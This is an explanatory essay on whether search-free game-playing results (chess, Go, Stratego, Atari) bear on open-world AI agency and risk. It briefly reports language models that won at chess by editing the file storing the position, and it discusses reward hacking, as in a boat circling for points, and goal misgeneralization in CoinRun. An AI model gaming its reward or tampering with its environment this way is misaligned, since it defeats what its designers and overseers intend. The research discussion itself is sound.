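# Whether game-playing results transfer to open-world AI agency and risk

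## How AI plays games without search, and why risk debates cite it

In 1997 a computer beat the reigning world chess champion, and in 2016 another beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Both programs relied on search, which means they worked through possible moves and replies and compared where these led before choosing a move. Researchers have since built neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training) that play both games well without explicit search. The network takes in the position, and its output determines the move.

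Both sides of the debate about whether advanced AI is dangerous cite these results on search-free play, but they draw opposite conclusions. The debate concerns agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe a situation, choose an action and then face the resulting situation. Risk pessimists think AI agents are likely to escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Risk optimists think this is unlikely, at least with current methods.

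### What the network does and what search adds

A policy network is a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. In chess or Go, the input encodes the board, and the output gives a probability for each move. Most game systems add a second output, the value, which estimates who will win from the current position.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, combines the two. DeepMind (2017) announced it in October as a system that learned entirely by self-play, starting with random moves and playing against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position and outputs both the move probabilities (p) and the value (v). AlphaZero applies the same method to chess.

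Search is a separate program wrapped around this network. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built a small system of the AlphaZero type and sets out the steps. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network there once, then carries the value back up the line and updates the average for every move along the way. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and usually plays the move it has visited most. At each fork it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

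Q(s, a) + 1.5 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far for move a in position s, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). P is the probability the network gave the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 80 visits. Move B has a probability of 0.2, an average value of 0.05 and 10 visits. A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.32, so the next visit goes to B, even though its average value is slightly lower.

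Search corrects the network's first guess. In Braun's illustration, the network initially favours a move that wins a pawn. Search then finds a dangerous reply, the capture's average value drops, and later visits go to a safer move.

All this depends on the program having the rules, which let it compute exactly what position follows each move. Outside games, a system that looks ahead usually needs a world model instead, an internal representation it uses to predict how its actions will affect its environment.

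With the search switched off, the program runs the network once and plays the most probable move. Extra thinking time doesn't improve the move, because one pass through the network takes the same amount of computation in every position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports signs that one chess network still does some look-ahead internally, computing and using information about future moves within that single pass.

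### The network alone against the full system

Players' strength in both games is usually given as an Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores against each other, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. A rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents used to calculate it.

Silver and colleagues trained their final version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then entered it in a tournament with earlier Go programs at five seconds a move. The full system, which uses tree search, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055.

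Without search, the network is close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion in October 2015. AlphaGo Fan scored 3,144 in the same tournament, and on those ratings the network should take nearly four points in every ten games against it. But the network is far weaker than its own full system, which rated 2,130 points higher. By the Elo formula, the network would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full system, though that figure is only an extrapolation, far beyond any match that anyone played.

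Chess shows the same pattern. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero and its open-source re-creation, Leela Chess Zero, with and without search in a single tournament. Braun tested one small network with several amounts of search.

| System | Network alone | With search | Amount of search per move | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
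| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, older network (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Small AlphaZero-type network (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches | Braun |

The three sets of measurements use different scales, so only the gap within a row is meaningful. Braun's intermediate results are more informative than the endpoints because they show that a little search makes up for much of what the network lacks on its own. Just 100 searches per move raised the network from 1,658 to 2,456 points, while going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added only 137.

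### DeepMind's chess transformer

The result people now cite most came from DeepMind in early 2024. Goldberg (2024) explains in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search* that it drew attention because every earlier grandmaster-level chess program had used search in some form.

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a chess website. For every legal move in each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given a position and one legal move, the network learned to predict which of 128 bands between 0% and 100%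 contained Stockfish's estimate. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

Memorization cannot explain how well the network plays without search. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles, and it found the full solution to 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in its training data.

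The network earned a rating of 2895 against humans in online blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game, and 2299 against bots on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues then fixed the scale of DeepMind's tournament among engines by setting the network's rating to 2299, so the matching tournament figure does not independently confirm its rating against bots.

The paper suggests three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points, without deciding between them. First, people tend to resign lost games, while bots play on, which exposes a flaw in the network. Its training labels give every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or five, so the network can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Second, most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two pools hardly mix and their ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network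 makes occasional tactical mistakes, which a bot may punish more severely than a person would.

To fix the first problem, the program consulted Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. Stockfish uses search, so search helped the "searchless" player finish won games. This probably matters little for the player's strength in contested positions, where the network chose moves alone.

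"Grandmaster level" is the most widely repeated part of the claim, and the weakest. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, use "master" instead. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from games over a physical board, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, with hours per game. "Master" seems about right on present evidence, and it is still a remarkable level for a program that never explores the moves that might follow.

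### Leela's network in 2026

Leela's developers have meanwhile produced stronger networks that use much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a 191-million-parameter version without tree search, on a scale that again sets DeepMind's transformer at 2299. The network was rated 2374 ± 37 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move that DeepMind's transformer did.

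A second way of using the same network gave 2466. The program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move with the best value. This is strictly a search one move deep, because the program generates future positions, though people count it as play without search. The 2374 figure is therefore a better measure of play without search. It has changed little recently. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, measured 2347 for a predecessor, a difference within the margin of error.

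It is uncertain how that translates to human strength. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* guesses that an earlier Leela network would rate about 2400 on the international chess federation's scale, where a grandmaster title requires 2500. Miłosz and colleagues know of only one reported set of games by any searchless network outside online blitz, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, which is too few games to settle the question.

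Leela's network is weaker when a win requires a long exact sequence of moves. Miłosz and colleagues gave a released Leela network positions with a forced checkmate and counted a success only if every move kept the mate. Without search, it solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58% of mates in five. Explicit search is good at this sort of problem, and in October 2026 Badanin wrote in *CHSM8* that the leading search engines "remain far stronger than any model without search". *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a standard rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and the full Leela engine at 3444 on 19 April 2026. Those ratings are on a different scale from the 2374 figure, so they can't be compared with it directly.

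Search also produced the training data for all the strongest of these networks. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the moves its own search favoured, DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish's estimates, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which Leela searched 600 positions before each move. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a finished Leela network further through self-play without search, their best variant gained only about 17 points.

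### Two opposite lessons

Risk pessimists conclude from these results that a system can skilfully pursue an outcome without explicit planning. AlphaGo Zero's bare network reacts to each position without working out the consequences of its moves, yet it steers games towards a win against strong opponents, through positions it never met in training. If reacting can look so much like pursuing a goal, the pessimists argue, we can't assume that a system is safe until someone adds a planning component.

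The factual premise holds for Go and chess. AlphaGo Zero's network played at close to AlphaGo Fan's level without search, so the "boring" answer offered in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a post from an online forum, is incomplete. The post suggests that the original AlphaGo's policy network improved play so much merely by narrowing the tree of moves that search explores. But pessimists go too far if they conclude that planning is unimportant, since search adds hundreds of points or more in every row of the table above. And if the networks do look ahead internally, planning would be hard to see from outside rather than unnecessary, which is not obviously more comforting.

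Optimists reply that such skill exists only because games are artificial. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted how far AlphaGo Zero's method would generalize. The article contrasted Go's defined rules with a busy street, where a self-driving car meets unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows. Domingos was talking about usefulness, not danger, but the same doubt applies to both. Ruoss and colleagues make a related point about their own work, writing that concerns about the effects of large transformers on society "do not apply to closed domains, such as chess".

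Four conditions do most of the work in the optimists' argument:

- **Closed rules.** A fixed, complete list states which actions the game permits and what each one does.
- **Full observability.** Everything relevant to the best action is visible at the moment of choice.
- **Fixed objective.** The goal stays the same throughout, and the rules can score it without dispute.
- **Unlimited cheap practice.** A computer can play millions of games at little cost, and losing one harms nobody.

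In an open-world task, nobody can specify in advance all the possible actions, the relevant facts or the standard of success. Negotiating a lease is a small example. Either side may propose a term the other has never considered. The tenant cannot see the landlord's finances, and may decide halfway through that a shorter lease matters more than a lower rent. Neither side can repeat the same negotiation a million times to find out what works.

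The optimists' conclusion holds only if search-free skill depends on the four conditions, so that an AI loses the skill when they are absent. The fact that chess meets all four and a lease negotiation meets none isn't enough to establish this dependence. Researchers can test for it by relaxing one condition at a time, in games that hide information or change their rules, and measuring how much of the skill remains.

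## Closed rules and full observation

Someone who takes over a half-finished chess game can find the best move without knowing how the position arose, because the rules determine what each move does and everything relevant to the choice is visible. Since the best move depends only on the position, one could in principle write a table that lists a best move for every position. A player with this table would never need to look ahead. Chess has too many positions to write them all out, but a policy network is in effect a compressed, imperfect version of the table.

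"Position" here means slightly more than where the pieces stand. It also includes whether each side may still castle and whether the same position has occurred before, since a player can claim a draw at the third occurrence. Even in chess, a network that receives only the arrangement of the pieces lacks some of the information it needs.

The usual formal version of this idea is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). It has four parts:

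- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s

Closed rules mean that S, A and T are complete and never change. Full observability means that the agent always knows which state it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the earlier history adds nothing. The value of a state under the best possible play, V*, then satisfies this equation:

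V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The best policy uses only the current state s and picks whichever action gives the maximum. Kaelbling and colleagues credit Ronald Howard with proving that one such policy is optimal from every starting state.

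The sum accounts for future outcomes. Search estimates it during play, but a network can learn the same estimates during training and then choose actions from the current state alone.

Chess has an opponent instead of this model's fixed probabilities, but the conclusion still holds. In games where both players see everything, a player can simply choose the move that leads to the position with the highest value, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

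Closed rules and full observation do not guarantee that a network can learn to map positions to correct moves well. Without search, Leela's network often misses long forced mates, even though the board alone determines the correct answer.

### Acting on unreliable clues

An agent can easily end up without full observation. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot reacts only to what it currently sees, it must do the same thing at every junction that looks the same. To do better, it has to remember something about where it has been.

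A partially observable Markov decision process adds two parts to the model. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer sees the state. It can instead keep a belief state b, which assigns each state a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it calculates its new belief in each state s′:

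b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · [ Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

This time the sum runs over the states s the agent might have been in, and it gives the probability that the action led to each new state. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

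In the paper's "tiger" problem, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a 1-point penalty, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

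With no clue, opening either door has an expected reward of 0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 100 = −45. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is then still negative, at 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5. A second clue from the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7, before subtracting the penalty for listening. If the second clue comes from the right instead, the two clues cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

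An agent that reacts only to the latest sound can't combine clues, so it averages at best −6.5 points for each door it opens. An agent that waits until one side has two more clues than the other listens 2.7 times per round on average and gains about 4 points per round, after subtracting the points it loses by listening.

That rule is the best long-run policy, according to Kaelbling and colleagues' calculations. An agent that follows it needs only a running count of clues, so it can act without computing probabilities or searching future positions, despite the hidden information. All the planning happened beforehand, much as a network's skill comes from its training. Less reliable clues require more memory. At 65% reliability the agent must wait for a lead of five, and nobody knows a general limit on how much memory the best policy may require.

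The tiger problem illustrates the general result that a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice, so the agent can choose a best action from the belief alone. A mapping from inputs to best actions therefore still exists when information is hidden, but it is harder to learn because the input has to capture the relevant history.

### Stratego with and without search

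An opponent, unlike the tiger, may be trying to mislead the player. A bluff works only if the player makes the same move often enough with a strong piece. The bluff's value therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces, as well as on the current position. Good players also have to randomize, since an opponent can learn to exploit any fixed habit. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

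The board game Stratego is a severe test of this. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and learns an enemy piece's rank only when it meets one of their own. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands. The search methods that succeeded in poker require too much computation at this scale.

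DeepMind's program DeepNash played Stratego without search. Its network took as input the program's own pieces, the public information about both sides and the last 40 moves (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). The network never calculated explicit probabilities for the opponent's hidden pieces.

Ordinary self-play tends to go in circles in such games, as each strategy gives way to its counter. Perolat and colleagues therefore penalized the network for straying from a reference policy. In simplified form, where r is the game's own reward, a player's modified reward for action a is

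r − η · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

with a matching term of opposite sign for the opponent. Here π(a) is the probability the current policy gives the action, π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and η sets the size of the penalty. Training continues until the policies settle, and the settled policy then becomes the new reference. In small games, repeating these steps provably leads to a Nash equilibrium. In Stratego the network can only approximate one.

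DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in its rankings. It also learned to play in ways people would call bluffing. In one game it chased an 8, a strong piece, with a low-ranked Scout, as though the Scout were the top-ranked 10. The opponent brought up the Spy, the only movable piece that can beat a 10 by attacking it, and lost it to the Scout. In another game DeepNash chose not to capture a 6 with its 9, probably because doing so would have revealed the 9.

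The Gravon ranking overstates how strong DeepNash was. Sokota and colleagues report that most serious players had left the site by then and that the remaining opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, so it was an expert player but fell short of the best humans. Sokota and colleagues built a rival system, which gave them some interest in the comparison, but the championship record supports them.

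Their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15 of their 20 games, drawing 4 and losing 1. It used search in that match. Before each move, a second network generated plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then played out each candidate move from those arrangements, with its main network choosing the moves for both sides, and raised the probability of choosing the candidates that did well.

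Search helped less in Stratego than it does in chess or Go. It raised Ataraxos's Elo rating by 123 points, from 2095 to 2218, compared with a gain of more than 2,000 for AlphaGo Zero. The games and the amounts of search differ, and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings can understate real differences in Stratego because good players randomize so much. Even so, most of the program's strength evidently comes from the network. When the team removed a constraint that kept the searched policy close to the network's own, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network alone, because the search was exploiting quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

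The clearest evidence for search-free play comes from Barrage Stratego, a competitive variant with eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues had not finished training the second network when the matches began, so they first entered the main network without search.

| Opponent (world rank) | Ataraxos version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | Network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
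| Sébastien Crot (3) | Network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The network's narrow win over Niemeijer could easily be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain its combined record of 91 wins and 50 losses against three of the world's top four players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information and much faster play. A transformer trained by self-play, and rewarded only for winning or losing, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

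So hidden information alone does not make search-free play fail, and optimists can't rest their case on it. But much in these games is fixed. A Stratego player doesn't know where each enemy piece is but does know exactly which 40 pieces exist. Self-play also reveals what every hidden piece is, and Ataraxos's second network learned to guess hidden pieces from that information. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, and a tenant negotiating a lease has no such simulator of the landlord.

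### Easier games, lower scores

Changing the rules after training harms performance far more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that had learned to play old Atari video games directly from the screen. Most earlier tests of this kind made the games harder, so a lower score might only have reflected the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues mostly made them easier, by overwriting values in the game's memory while it ran, for example to stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

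The table gives typical scores for agents trained only on the original game, using either PPO or IMPALA, two widely used methods.

| Game | Change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Pong | Opponent's paddle freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
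| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| Boxing | Player's figure is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |

In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier experiments had found that agents use this cue and play well as long as the paddle and ball move together. When the paddle is frozen, the cue misleads them. The agents had learned a mapping that works on the screens they saw in training, and it relied less on the ball's actual position than their scores suggested.

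About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the changed version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

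The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the networks. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the networks' parameters stayed fixed. People also already knew what a road is. Part of the gap may therefore come from the networks no longer learning, rather than from playing without search. But the networks' failures are striking even without the human comparison. A PPO agent that scores over 13,000 in Kangaroo scores nothing when the enemies are removed, even though it could then walk safely to the goal.

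IMPALA is a partial exception. Its average score across all the variations stayed above that of expert human players on the original games, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its network design and training method may explain this. The design can't fully explain it, because an appendix describes their PPO agent as using the same style of image-processing network. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels still performed well when colours changed, but most gameplay changes sharply reduced their scores.

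The formal model predicts some trouble of this kind. The best policy depends on T, so a policy that is optimal under one set of rules may not be optimal under another. Search offers some protection, because a searching program that receives the new rules can compute their consequences immediately, though the network guiding it would still reflect its training under the old rules. A search-free network has to learn again. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that such skill depends on the rules staying the same. However, it concerns networks that were each trained on a single game, and tests on wholly unfamiliar games are a better guide to what broader training can do.

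### Small worlds

Even the altered Atari games have closed rules. The rules differ from the ones in training, but a programmer could still list every action and its effect. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished problems of this sort from most of life in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). In Savage's theory of rational choice, a rational person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The belief calculation in the tiger problem follows the same pattern.

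Savage meant his decision theory only for what he called small worlds. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) explains the term through two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory to a large world, and adds that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". Most of everyday life does not count as one, and *Decision Analysis in the Chance Age* (2025), an essay by Savage's son, quotes his father's remark that fully rational planning was "utterly beyond our power… even to plan a picnic".

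The rules of chess determine every possibility, but there are too many for any player to examine in advance. Search-free networks handle this remarkably well, but they don't solve the problem of possibilities that the known rules don't include.

The tiger problem shows what can happen when a state is missing from the agent's model. Suppose there is a tiger behind both doors, and each sound is equally likely to come from either side. The agent's state set S contains only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right. After four sounds on average, the agent will have heard two more from one side than from the other. It will then be 97% sure that the other door is safe, open it and lose 100. More listening wouldn't help, because no sequence of sounds can raise the probability of a state that isn't in S.

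Binmore argues that when something unforeseen happens, a rational person should rethink the problem rather than only update within the old list of possibilities. His examples in the 2017 paper include the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light don't simply add together. There is no accepted formal account of how to do this rethinking well. Economists who stress dispersed knowledge point out that relevant facts may also be scattered among people who have never written them down.

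A game's rules may not describe every action available to an AI system. A chess network can only choose among legal moves. But when researchers asked language models to win at chess, some used their access to the computer running the game to edit the file that stored the position.

Even complete success in a small world, where every possibility can be listed in advance, is weak evidence about how a system behaves when it faces possibilities outside that list. This does not show that AI can't operate in large worlds. People also lack a complete list of possibilities, and they still manage everyday activities such as picnics.

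### Agents inside the world they act on

Games leave out one more thing, which is the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is also clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing that happens in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. According to Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with risks from advanced AI, an embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways:

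- It has no clearly defined channels for input and output.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't contain a complete model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world.

The standard theory of rational agents describes Alexei. Its most ambitious version is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, so the environments it considers cannot include AIXI itself. Similarly, the true world is too big to be one of an embedded agent's hypotheses, so many of the theory's guarantees fail for such an agent.

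Even simple choices become puzzling. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it understands itself well enough to predict that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. It then has to divide by zero to calculate what it would get by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for proofs about the results of its own actions. If it searches long enough, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic a false assumption implies anything.

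In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state several commonly alleged failures precisely for a variant of AIXI and prove that they occur.

These gaps in a theory of ideal reasoning don't show that real embedded agents must fail. Humans are embedded agents, and they reliably take the $10. Optimists can fairly say that no result in chess, Go or Stratego demonstrates competence at being part of the world. Pessimists can just as fairly reply that a game-playing program's good behaviour is uninformative for the same reason. A chess network can't copy itself, change its own parameters or interfere with whoever might switch it off, so the fact that it has never done these things is no evidence about how a system that could do them would behave.

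## A fixed goal that the rules can score

The third condition, a fixed objective, makes some moves better than others. Closed rules and full observation let a player know the position and what each move would do to it, but they don't rank the moves. If two people kept the board, the pieces and the way each piece moves, but agreed that the first player to lose everything except the king wins, many good chess moves would become blunders.

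### From a win condition to a policy

A win condition scores only finished games, but working backwards from it gives the value of every earlier position. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones can win at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. So a player facing four should take one stone, not two, to leave the opponent three.

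The general rule for games of this kind is

V(s) = max over a of [ −V(s′) ]

where s′ is the position after move a, and V is 1 if the player whose turn it is can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Chess works the same way. Nobody can carry the calculation through for the whole game, but every legal move has a correct value, whatever anyone thinks of it, and an estimate of that value can be right or wrong.

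Training estimates these values with less computation. AlphaGo Zero labelled every position in a finished game with the game's result, then adjusted the network to move its value output towards that label. One label is poor evidence, since a lost game can contain many good moves. Over millions of games these errors mostly average out, and as the players improve, the results come closer to what best play would give.

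Policy gradient methods instead adjust the move probabilities directly. After each game, training makes the moves the network played more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. Suppose the network chooses between moves A and B with equal probability, and wins 60% of the games in which it plays A and 40% of those in which it plays B. Out of 100 games with A, 60 raise A's probability and 40 lower it. Out of 100 games with B, 40 raise B's probability and 60 lower it. The network therefore comes to choose A more often, even though no one has explained why A is better.

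The reward is the only source of information about what the designer wants, and training adjusts the network only on the situations that come up during training. These limits cause little trouble in chess, where the reward measures exactly what the designer wants and the same win condition applies in every position. In other settings, either limit can produce a skilled system that does the wrong thing.

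### The boat that circled for points

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, people try to finish the course quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to go in circles instead. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so the best policy was to hit the same blocks again and again (DeepMind, 2020).

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose finishing the race takes two minutes and earns 70 points, while going around a small circle takes ten seconds and passes three one-point blocks that keep reappearing. A boat that finishes can't earn more than 70, because the race is over. A boat that circles passes 70 in just under four minutes and keeps scoring. Training succeeded in raising the score, but the score was a poor measure of the intended goal.

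Designers use such points for a good reason. A boat that starts by steering at random may never reach the finish line, so a reward for finishing alone would give it nothing to learn from. Points for partial progress are known as a shaping reward, and DeepMind notes that they can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), for instance how far along the course it lies, and pays

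F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. If γ is 1, the boat gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back. A circle ends where it began, so it earns exactly zero.

That remedy requires a reward for the true aim, which the shaping then leaves intact. Often the designer has only a stand-in. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that stand-ins are fragile in theory. It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. When an agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant and therefore useless as a guide.

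A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (its visit count). For each reward function, expected reward therefore rises fastest in one direction in the space of possible visit counts. If two functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

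This gives pessimists a reason to distrust any stand-in goal that training optimizes hard enough. But the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it. Useful unhackable pairs also exist when the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. DeepMind's chess transformer had a mild fault of this type. Its labels gave every forced checkmate the same 100%, and it was sometimes slow to finish won games, though it was still a very strong player.

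### The coin at the end of the level

Even when the score is correct, a network can learn a goal other than the one the score rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) separates the two using CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin.

The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored, so the score matched the aim. In all the training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The team then placed the coin at random in other accessible spots. The trained agent still competently reached the end of the level but went past the coin.

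More practice on the same levels would not have helped. A follow-up paper, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training with 100,000 different levels and 200 million time steps. In every level, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end bring the same reward, so which one the network learns depends on something else, such as which pattern is easier to pick up.

The Atari agents that tracked the opponent's paddle in Pong had also learned a cue that was only correlated with success, and they played badly when the cue failed. In CoinRun, the agent remains skilled but goes to the wrong place. This is the more worrying failure if the system is powerful, whether or not such programs have goals.

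Optimists can point out that varied training fixes the fault. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the levels, and the failure became less frequent as that proportion rose. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. So training does not have to cover every case the agent will later meet.

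The fix was easy because the experimenters had set up the misleading cue themselves and knew what it was. In an open-world task, nobody has a list of all the features that happened to accompany success in training. One proposed answer, the ACE method in the 2023 paper, lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without any reward information from them. That condition is more realistic, but a platform game with one misplaced coin is still a very small test of it.

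### Mathematics has gained a referee

Some real work now has a goal nearly as clear as checkmate. The best example is mathematics, because of proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The permitted steps correspond to legal moves, and reaching the stated theorem corresponds to a win.

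On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the problem a "warmup" to P ≠ NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science, and says people had seen it that way since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judges the result the year's most important in the field so far.

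The conjecture concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares, both add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 square has about 2.4 billion billion products, but the signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in several thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

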